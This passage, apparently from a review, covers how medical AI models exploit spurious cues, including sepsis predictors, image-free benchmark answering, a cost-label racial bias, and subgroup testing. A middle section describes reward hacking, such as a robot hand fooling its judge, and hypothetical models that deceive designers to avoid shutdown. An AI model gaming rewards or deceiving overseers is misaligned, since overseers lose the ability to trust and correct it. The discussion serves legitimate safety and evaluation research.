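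Other hospitals had also found that the warnings came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023, where the median warning time was zero minutes. Epic disagreed with the criticism, and a spokesperson said in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that several organisations had reported better patient outcomes using the model with different workflows.

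Epic released a second version in 2022 that appears to be much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 by the usual test, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians' first orders. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the new version still uses medication and procedures as inputs, but the small drop in AUC suggests that its score depends on them far less than the original's did. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

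However, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. The new scores therefore count patients with unrecognised sepsis as healthy, and those are the patients a warning system could help most. The label may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of seven hours before the standard definition of sepsis applied.

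The model's measured performance also depends on the evaluation method. Hospitals usually judge the model by each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version by that method, but 0.62 when they evaluated every prediction separately, which is how a nurse or doctor sees the predictions at the bedside.

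### Predicting diet from a knee

Hill and colleagues tested whether a network could predict things that no knee X-ray should reveal, such as whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts that their network predicted with moderate accuracy who avoided the beans, and argues that a model with any real understanding should not have been able to do so.

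That goes a little too far, because diet varies with age, sex and region, and the pneumonia and hip studies show that networks can extract the hospital and many patient traits from an X-ray. A statistician with the same information could also predict diet better than chance. The error would be to conclude that eating beans leaves a visible sign in the knee. People would reject that inference, but they readily accept the same one when the target is a disease. A score moderately above chance is therefore weak evidence that an image contains a sign of the thing predicted.

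### Medical questions answered without the image

Since 2025, researchers have found similar problems in multimodal models, general-purpose systems that accept both images and text. Developers usually test these models on multiple-choice questions, each with a medical image and often a short case history. The spurious cue can be in the text, so the obvious check is to test the model without the image.

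Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested models with and without the images on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5, then one of the leading models, answered 80.9% correctly with the images and 67.6% without them. On questions from *JAMA*, its score fell by less than four points without the images. These results don't show a fault on their own, because a good case history can point to the diagnosis. The team therefore selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed required the image, many of which asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, when random guessing would give 20%. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer, which was the right response but counted as wrong on the benchmark.

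In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options in each question with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With the image, it rose to 90.9%, since the unrelated options were easier to rule out. The drop to chance suggests that the extra points came from the original wrong options, which helped GPT-5 pick the right one either because of how test writers choose plausible alternatives or because the model had memorised some of the questions.

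Such models can still use images when they have them. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The team interprets the drop as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret. A model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7% on the new versions, so GPT-5 must have changed its answer in response to the image in at least a third of cases.

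Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images, across six benchmarks, three of them medical. The models also described the missing images in confident detail, which the researchers call a mirage. When asked to interpret scans that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro often reported serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload fails in a clinic, a user might therefore get a frightening diagnosis with no sign that the image was missing.

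Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without any of the images. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. The held-out questions shared patterns of wording with the training questions, so a high rank on that benchmark is no evidence of skill with X-rays.

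GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Developers who screen their questions by telling a model to guess may therefore miss many that it can answer from the text.

Asadi and colleagues also tried to repair three benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. For MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the filter overcorrects. It keeps only questions on which the model's text-based guess was wrong, so the model fails whenever the image does not change that guess. The cleaned scores are useful for comparing the three models, and the team claims no more than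 that.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the training loss. Let A be the answer, V the image and Q the question. They prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has an average loss only slightly worse than the best model overall when the question gives most of the answer away:

L(best model that ignores the image) − L(best model) = I(A; V | Q)

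The right-hand side, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer is always yes or no and the image fully determines it. A model that ignores the image can't get its average loss below 0.69 if the question gives no hint, but it can reach 0.33 if the wording makes one answer 90% likely. Training data also rarely include a missing or mismatched image, so the loss doesn't reward a model for declining to answer.

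The team tested this explanation by retraining ten models with downloadable weights, adding blank and wrong images to the training data with a refusal as the correct response. The material ranged from chest X-rays to scanned documents. Before retraining, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of questions with a blank or wrong image, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. Most of the remaining errors involved images of the right kind but from the wrong case, such as another patient's X-ray. Retraining also made one model wrongly decline questions that had the correct image, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs.

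### Why these cases give no failure rate

Most of the cues in the clinical cases were traces of medical care. Someone sent a patient to a ward with a particular scanner, drew around a mole or ordered a blood culture, often because they suspected something, and the model used the traces these actions left in the data. Such a model tends to do best on patients clinicians have already identified, who need it least. To expose these cues, researchers needed information beyond the image and its label, such as scanner records or the time of a doctor's order.

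One disease can also act as a cue for another. *RoentMod* describes a tool that adds signs of a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray. When the tool added signs of one disease, current models also gave higher probabilities for others. Some of these increases may be reasonable, because several lung diseases look alike and the tool may have added signs of more than one.

These examples don't show how common this failure is among medical models, because people went looking for failures and published the ones they found. Suppose hospitals use 1,000 models, researchers examine the 50 that look most suspicious, and 20 of those rely on a spurious cue. The true failure rate could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the other 950 models relies on one, to 97%, if all of them do.

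Published cases could make failures seem too common, because a dramatic collapse makes a better paper than a model that passes. They could also make failures seem too rare, because many developers never check for them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a finding that only 7% of 41 randomised trials of machine learning reported details of the system's errors. Successes such as the Australian hip model and the second sepsis model show that failure is not inevitable, but neither the successes nor the failures are a random sample. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to draw models at random from a complete list, such as every imaging product that a regulator cleared in a given year, and run the same tests on each.

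## What kind of specification failure these cases are

There are at least three reasons a model can score well and still fail the patients who matter. The label may measure the wrong thing. The labels may be right, but the average score may give little weight to the patients who most need help. Or the disease and a spurious cue may fit the training data equally well, and the model may learn the cue. The failures look alike, but detecting each one takes different evidence.

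### A label that measures the wrong thing

The clearest example comes from insurance records rather than images. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to decide which patients to consider. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product. They had unusually good access to data: the product's inputs, its scores, the outcome its developers had trained it to predict, and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

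The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to calculate a risk score for the next. The claims covered diagnoses, drugs and costs, and the developers left out race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile as candidates for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score. In a simulation, the team replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

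The cause was the label, because the developers had trained the software to predict the cost of a patient's care. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, the demands of work and child care, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. Patients who were ill but received less care had lower costs, so the software gave them lower scores.

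An audit comparing predicted with actual costs for each race would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the model would also have passed a conventional check on whether cost was a valid measure. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a different outcome, the patients' health.

To see how much the label mattered, they trained three new models the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

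| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was also reasonably accurate on the outcomes it had not been trained to predict, so ordinary accuracy measures gave little indication that the choice of outcome mattered. But the share of Black patients in the selected group nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom.

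Doctors made the final decisions about most patients and could have corrected the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Obermeyer and colleagues interpret this as a small correction by doctors, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

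The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because they kept the same inputs and training process, the drop is strong evidence that the label was the cause.

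The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If patients with poor access to care have more undiagnosed illness, the count understates their needs too. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool for choosing among candidate labels. The tool needed the records of only 1,024 patients in this case, but it can compare only outcomes already recorded.

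### Correct labels and a lopsided average

Even a perfect predictor of cost would have chosen the wrong patients. But when the labels are correct, a perfect model has no failing subgroup, however the average is weighted. The weights matter only when the model makes mistakes, because they determine how much each mistake counts in the average.

The chest drain case belongs here at least in part. Apart from the errors in ChestX-ray14's labels, "pneumothorax" was the right label for the untreated patients, but they were a minority of the positive cases. To find the gap, Oakden-Rayner needed to know which patients had drains; a different outcome measure would not have revealed it. Obermeyer and colleagues already had the equivalent information because the hospital recorded race, but dividing the patients by race would have revealed little without a better measure of need.

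### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 chest X-rays. In 500 of them the patient has a collapsed lung and a drain, and in the other 500 the patient has neither. One model has learned to flag collapsed lungs, and another has learned to flag drains.

| Lung | Drain | Images in the dataset | Lung model | Drain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Yes | 500 | Flags | Flags |
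| Healthy | No | 500 | Clears | Clears |
| Collapsed | No | 0 | Flags | Clears |
| Healthy | Yes | 0 | Clears | Flags |

Both models classify all 1,000 images correctly, so no audit of their answers on this dataset can tell them apart. Their accuracy is the same on any subset an auditor might choose, whether by age, sex, scanner or an algorithm's clusters. Labelling the drains doesn't help, because everyone with a drain is ill and everyone without one is healthy. The auditor needs an image of an ill patient without a drain or a healthy patient with one, and must get it from somewhere else or make it by editing an existing image.

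If we add ten patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, the drain model misses all ten, but its overall sensitivity is still 500 out of 510, or 98%. The dataset is no longer ambiguous, because the two models differ on these ten patients, but the average barely reflects the difference because the other 500 patients all have drains.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning. Their illustration is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" then earns almost as much reward as "go to the cheese". Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals come apart, and suppose that training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. If

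α ≤ ε,

then a mouse that always heads for the corner can pass as fully trained, because it loses at most α on average. After training, suppose that the goals come apart in a share β of the mazes and that pursuing the wrong one there can cost more than C. The mouse can then fall short by more than βC on average. With α = ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a loss of at most 0.02 in training becomes a loss of more than 0.45 in use. The theorem establishes that training can end with such a mouse, not that it will.

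Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. They prove that this works when the training method comes close enough to its ideal. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than standard training but still sometimes failed. The remedy assumes that developers can produce mazes in which the goals require different behavior, and that the reward is correct there. A hospital archive with no undrained patients can't supply such cases, and a cost label would give the wrong feedback on them.

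The three failures differ in what a perfect test score would mean:

| Failure | What a perfect score would mean | What it takes to detect the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The model may still choose the wrong patients | A different outcome measure |
| Lopsided average | No subgroup in the test data is failing | Subgroup labels |
| Ambiguous data | The model has learned the disease, the cue or some mixture | Cases where the disease and the cue come apart |

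Real cases can combine these kinds of failure. The early COVID-19 models came closest to pure ambiguity when all their positive images came from one collection and all their negative images from another. The chest drain data were only partly ambiguous, because they included a minority of undrained patients. The sepsis studies that counted patients as septic only if staff had treated them used a wrong label, and dividing the data into subgroups would not recover the patients whom everyone missed.

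### Flawed specification or goal misgeneralization

AI safety researchers disagree about how to classify models that learn a cue. One candidate is goal misgeneralization, the subject of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It requires a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not in new conditions, and a system whose skills still work in those conditions. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the right end of the level, and the agent learns to run to the right.

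In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and tried making the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward, which suggests it had been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end. When the coin's position varied within the last fifth of the level during training, agents learned to collect it wherever it was.

Shah and colleagues distinguish such cases from specification gaming, in which the feedback itself is wrong. The feedback in CoinRun was correct but underspecified, meaning that more than one goal fitted it. They also interpret several image classifiers as examples of goal misgeneralization, including the pneumonia model that recognised hospitals and a skin cancer model that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from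 Google DeepMind, keeps this distinction between incorrect and underspecified specifications.

Yet both medical cases also appear on a well-known list of specification gaming examples compiled by Victoria Krakovna, who co-authored the paper by Shah and colleagues. The blog Healthcare Economist reproduces both entries, and Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) describes the one about rulers.

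The overlap comes from two definitions of "specification". Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. By that definition, a task is badly specified if, in every training X-ray that shows a collapsed lung, the patient also has a chest drain, even if every label is correct. Shah and colleagues mean only the function that scores the model's answers, so by their definition the same task is correctly specified.

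The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong sees goal misgeneralization and misspecification as variations of one problem, the designers' failure to communicate what they want. Armstrong cites the chest drain case and calls the model a drain detector, but this overstates the problem, since the model still performed well above chance on cases without drains. Armstrong proposes a classifier that identifies both possible rules, "collapsed lung" and "chest drain", and prompts its developers to choose the one they meant. Armstrong's company tried this approach on CoinRun, using extra levels in which the coin had moved, and one answer from a person was enough to settle which goal was right.

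This is a promising way to deal with ambiguous data. The system still needs cases where the two rules disagree, but nobody has to label them in advance. It would probably not have helped with the health-cost algorithm, though. A system trained on costs would produce different ways to predict costs, because those fit its labels best, and nothing in its training would lead it to propose illness as an alternative. "Failure to communicate" fairly describes both problems, but Shah and colleagues' division is more useful for detection because it separates faulty labels from missing cases.

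The terms also vary between papers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes many cases of misspecification to under-specification, while the Google DeepMind paper links under-specification to misgeneralization. The DeepMind paper also notes that misspecification and misgeneralization can occur together, as would happen if a model trained to predict costs learned to recognise expensive hospitals instead.

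Some medical cases may not meet Shah and colleagues' definition. They require the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it could learn to do the task well with a little extra training. If the model lacks that capability, they call the problem a failure of capability. The hip fracture model that worked from shrunken X-rays may never have been able to detect fractures. The pneumonia model did more than detect the hospital, since it scored well above chance within single hospitals, although cues such as the ward's scanner may explain some of that.

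A model can also learn something between the intended rule and the cue. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. When the agent then played for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but it still picked up some apples. The training data contained enough information to separate the two goals, since only apples ever earned a reward.

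### How far the comparison with reward hacking goes

Most of the medical studies tested finished models, so they can't show what happened to the intended objective while training raised the proxy. In the experiments on Stanford's CheXpert images, a larger training set raised scores on images with and without drains, which is not reward hacking. The MIT study comes closer to reward hacking, because models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse on a large subset of new images. But it compared separate models and did not follow any of them through training.

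Pan and colleagues could measure both the proxy reward and the true reward because they worked in simulations and chose the true reward themselves. They tested nine flawed proxies in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. For five of them, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and for four of those five it dropped suddenly.

In one task, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The proxy was the average speed of all the cars, and the true objective included short commutes. Small networks slowed the traffic slightly and merged. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway could keep moving. Average speed rose, but the stuck car's delay also raised the average commute time. Like the undrained patients, the stuck car was in a small minority, so its failure did little to lower the score.

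Pan and colleagues then checked whether hacking happened only with proxies that correlated poorly with the true reward from the start. For each agent, they took one version from the first 1% of training and another from the point where the proxy reward was highest, ran each 30 times, and calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. The correlation was lower in the later version but usually still high. It was negative in only one of the four environments they examined, the motorway task.

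A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards doesn't make the proxy safe. The two can rise and fall together across runs of one policy because some runs are easier than others, even if the policy does badly overall. The strength of the correlation still matters. Pan and colleagues saw no hacking where the two rewards were very highly correlated and the most where the correlation was negative. Health costs are a medical parallel. They are closely related to illness across patients, but the relationship differs by race.

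Pan and colleagues' insulin task reverses the proxy and the goal in the health-cost case. Its proxy was the patient's health risk, and its true reward was the cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave so much more insulin that the treatment became more expensive overall. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whose objective the designers adopt, as it does when a hospital decides which patients a model should serve first.

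An image classifier has fewer ways to go wrong than these agents. It learns from a fixed set of examples, so it can exploit only the cues they contain. An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, and it can find loopholes that nobody has recorded. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it. They also warn that a system acting in the real world could tamper with its own reward, whereas a pneumonia classifier cannot change its labels. Medical language models trained on a reward are closer to such agents, because they learn from their own answers.

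A classifier also has no motive to hide a failure. Shah and colleagues expect the worst cases of goal misgeneralization to involve a model that knows its designers would object and deceives them to avoid a shutdown. The chest drain model gives the same output for an image whether a radiologist is auditing it or a hospital is using it. Classifiers are therefore an easy test for detection methods. A method that fails on them will probably struggle with a system that behaves differently under observation, but passing this test does not guarantee that it will work on such a system.

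In one respect, though, a deceptive model might be easier to catch than a classifier that relies on chest drains. Shah and colleagues point out that a deceptive model's internal computation may encode the information that its behaviour is unwanted, and researchers could look for that. The classifier encodes no such information, so the same search would not reveal its flaw.

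## Schema completion: listing and labelling subgroups in advance

The most direct way to find a failing subgroup is to decide before testing which kinds of cases matter, label them in the test data, and score the model on each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion, because it adds distinctions missing from the original labels.

### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. A clinician or a professional body lists the subgroups that might matter and defines each one. For collapsed lungs, the list could include patients without a drain, patients lying down and patients with broken ribs.
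2. Specialists mark these subgroups in the test set. They leave the training data alone, so the model stays the same.
3. The developer runs the model and computes its sensitivity, AUC or another measure for each subgroup.
4. The developer compares these scores with the overall score, using a rule for what counts as a failure.

Labelling only the test data keeps the work manageable, because training sets are usually much larger, but it means schema completion can measure a weakness without repairing it. A developer who then repairs the model needs fresh test data. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises using a test set only once, on the finished product. It cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being meaningful once people make it a target. The same applies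 to a list of subgroups, which becomes another proxy if a developer keeps adjusting a model until every listed subgroup passes.

Researchers have used two different rules to decide whether a subgroup fails. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for subgroups whose scores differed from the overall score by more than chance would explain. Seah and colleagues, who tested a commercial system on collapsed lungs, required evidence that no subgroup was much worse. A subgroup passed only if the confidence interval for its difference in AUC excluded a drop of 0.05 or more. For patients who were not upright, the AUC was 0.013 lower than overall, with a confidence interval from 0.030 lower to 0.001 higher, so that subgroup passed.

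A small subgroup tends to pass the first rule, because chance could explain almost any gap, and to fail the second, because the interval is too wide to exclude a large drop. The second rule is safer for a medical product, but its margin still has to be chosen carefully. The commercial system had an overall AUC of 0.981, so it ranked 1.9% of pairs in the wrong order. A drop of 0.05 would raise that to 6.9%, more than three times as many.

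### Hip fractures and limb X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried schema completion on the Australian hip fracture model that had kept its near-perfect score when researchers matched the patients. Its AUC in this test was 0.994. Oakden-Rayner labelled the 643 fractures by position and how far the broken pieces had moved.

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
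| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 98.3% |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 100% |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |
| Cervical (across the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtrochanteric (further down the bone) | 29 | 95.7% |

The sensitivities for subtle and cervical fractures were significantly lower than the overall figure, but the AUCs were not, so a developer who compared only AUCs would have missed the problem. The threshold explains part of the difference. When the team set it low enough to flag half of the patients without a fracture, the model found every cervical fracture but only 95% of the subtle ones. A hospital could therefore catch more cervical fractures by accepting more false alarms, but a few subtle fractures scored lower than half of the hips without a fracture.

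The team attributes these results to rarity and subtle features, two of its four proposed causes of poor subgroup performance. Rarity alone can't explain the results, since subtrochanteric fractures were rarer than cervical ones and the model found a larger share of them, although 29 cases are too few to be sure.

The second test used the MURA limb and joint X-rays, which are labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The team trained a model on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease (worn joints).

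The labels were a large part of the problem. Radiologists had produced them during ordinary work, and another radiologist who reviewed the images found that only 60% of those with worn joints had been labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with fractures. The model therefore learned from its training data that many worn joints were normal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave out findings they consider unimportant, and they doubt that this gap would harm patients, because worn joints are rarely urgent or unexpected.

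The fractures in MURA may deserve more attention, even though they were not the weakest subgroup. With the threshold low enough to flag half of the normal cases, the model still missed 11% of the fractures. The size of a performance gap does not show how much it matters, so whoever lists the subgroups also has to judge how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### What 38 fractures can prove

A high overall score puts only a loose limit on how badly a model can do on a small subgroup. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the subgroup's share of the diseased cases, the lowest possible sensitivity for the subgroup is

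S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The hip model missed about 12 of 643 fractures. If all 12 had been subtle, it would have found only 26 of the 38 subtle fractures, or 68%, with the same overall score of 98.1%. For a subgroup that makes up 14% of cases, an overall sensitivity of 84% is compatible with finding none of them.

Labelling the subgroup replaces this worst case with a measurement, but a measurement on 38 cases is imprecise. A sensitivity of 90% corresponds to roughly 34 fractures found and four missed. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval for such a proportion. With p as the observed proportion, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96, the interval is

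[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 34/38 and n = 38, the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.96. At the lower end the model would miss about one subtle fracture in four, and at the upper end about one in 24. A hospital might accept the second rate but would probably reject the first.

The same 38 cases are fairly convincing evidence that subtle fractures are harder for the model, though they leave the size of the gap very uncertain. If the model's true sensitivity for subtle fractures were 98.1%, the chance of it missing four or more of the 38 would be about 0.6%.

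A difference of a few cases would also change the estimate, and the published figures are inconsistent by about that many. The four displacement groups in the table add up to all 643 fractures, but their sensitivities imply about eight misses, not 12. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

To estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points, a developer needs about 139 diseased cases in the subgroup. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the hip fractures, so a test set would need about 2,350 fractures to include that many. Walston and colleagues applied the same calculation to studies of software that detects tuberculosis. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, a study needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women to measure sensitivity separately for each sex. They judged 14 of 21 datasets too small for this, even though sex is one of the easiest subgroups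 to fill.

### Tubes, catheters and pacemakers

Schema completion can also reveal weaknesses in a model trained on unusually detailed labels. Tang, Seah and colleagues (*Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, 2023) tested a newer version of the 124-finding commercial system from the collapsed lung study. Hospitals often take a chest X-ray after inserting a tube to check its position, because a misplaced tube can injure or kill the patient. A radiologist and an intensive care doctor agreed on definitions beforehand, then labelled the type and position of each tube.

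The system detected breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central lines with AUCs above 0.99. Its AUCs for judging whether the device was in a satisfactory position were 0.86 to 0.91. Tang and colleagues computed the position AUCs only for patients who had the device. Including everyone else would have inflated the scores, because a patient without a device is easy to classify as not having a misplaced one.

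They then divided central lines, which deliver drugs into large veins, by type:

| Type of central line | Cases with an unsatisfactory position | Found | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jugular | 32 | 25 | 0.87 (0.79–0.94) |
| Subclavian | 16 | 12 | 0.89 (0.78–0.97) |
| Dialysis | 6 | 5 | 0.90 (0.70–1.00) |
| Inserted through the arm | 23 | 14 | 0.79 (0.66–0.89) |

Lines inserted through the arm had the lowest score, though the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues suggest that these lines are thinner and harder to see, and that their tips end up in more varied places. The result still fits the general pattern, because even with 124 findings in the schema, the labels distinguished satisfactory from unsatisfactory positions but not one type of line from another.

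Small subgroups can give misleading results. The test set included only four badly placed feeding tubes of the narrowest type. The system found all four, and the published AUC is 1.00 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. That interval was calculated by repeatedly resampling the same patients, which can't produce an error if the original sample has none. The Wilson interval for four out of four runs from 51% to 100%. The test set also had 51 tracheostomy tubes, which enter the windpipe through the neck, but all of them were satisfactorily placed. The study therefore can't show whether the system would recognise a badly placed one. Identifying an empty subgroup like this shows developers which cases they still need to collect.

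The study lists Annalise.ai, which sells the system, among its affiliations. Seven of the nine researchers were employed by the company or seconded to it at the time of the collapsed lung study. They chose the subgroups, and the test images came partly from the same sources as the training data. They published the weak result for arm lines, but an outside team might have chosen harder subgroups.

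In a more recent evaluation from Osaka, *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) tested a research system on 375 patients. Of these, 37 had a medical device visible on the X-ray, most often a pacemaker. The system could run at a sensitive setting, which flags more, or a specific setting, which flags less. The table shows how often it correctly cleared patients who had no lung opacity (a nodule, mass or dense patch).

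| Reader | Patients with a device | Patients without a device |
|---|---|---|
| System, sensitive setting | 10.0% | 41.7% |
| System, specific setting | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Radiologists without the system, two sessions | 45.0% and 46.7% | 55.7% and 60.3% |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 2 of 20 patients with a device and 90 of 216 without. Even with so few patients, the gap is probably real, since the Wilson interval for 2 of 20 runs from 3% to 30%. At the specific setting, the gap is small enough to be due to chance, so a developer who tested only that setting could have missed the problem.

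This gap does not establish that the system treated devices as a sign of disease. The radiologists also cleared fewer of the patients with devices, perhaps because these patients' X-rays are more complicated. "Medical device" is also a coarse label. Only two of the 375 patients had a chest tube, too few to tell whether this system has the same weakness as the models trained on ChestX-ray14.

### What a list leaves out

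Schema completion protects only against the failures that someone thought to list. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic traits such as sex, race or age. Only 14% used clinical factors such as tumour size, and 5% used features of the hospital or equipment, such as the make of scanner. A study limited to sex, race and age could easily have missed the chest drain gap.

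Asking more people can lengthen the list of subgroups. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford's hospital system, and asked whether some groups were more likely to be harmed than others. From the answers, the team identified 11 groups that might be at risk, most of them defined by clinical or socioeconomic circumstances. The team did not test whether the tools performed worse for these groups.

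Even a very long list can miss subgroups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a chest X-ray collection that records more than 80 factors, and an algorithm still found groups with larger gaps than the recorded factors had shown. Some subgroups may also be invisible in the images, and a radiologist can't label those without other records.

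Combining attributes makes the list grow quickly. Suppose a developer records five: sex (two values), age band (four), scanner maker (three), severity (three) and whether a device is visible (two). That gives

2 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144

complete combinations. Broader groups matter too, such as women with mild disease on any scanner. To count them, give each attribute an extra value, "any", and leave out the one group that contains everybody:

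3 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 − 1 = 719.

If the 643 hip fractures were spread evenly over the 144 complete combinations, each would have fewer than five. Testing all 719 groups at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 36 false alarms on average, even if the model worked equally well for everyone. Seah and colleagues made eight comparisons and reduced their significance level from 0.05 to 0.00625 to compensate. The same correction for 719 comparisons would reduce it to about 0.00007, and few small subgroups could meet that standard. In practice, someone has to choose a short list of subgroups and leave the rest untested.

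Even then, labelling takes a lot of work. For the test set used in both studies of the commercial system, three chest radiologists each examined all 2,568 X-ray studies. Labelling the type and position of each tube took further work. Homeyer and colleagues recommend recording as much as possible when collecting the images, because recovering missing details later is difficult or impossible.

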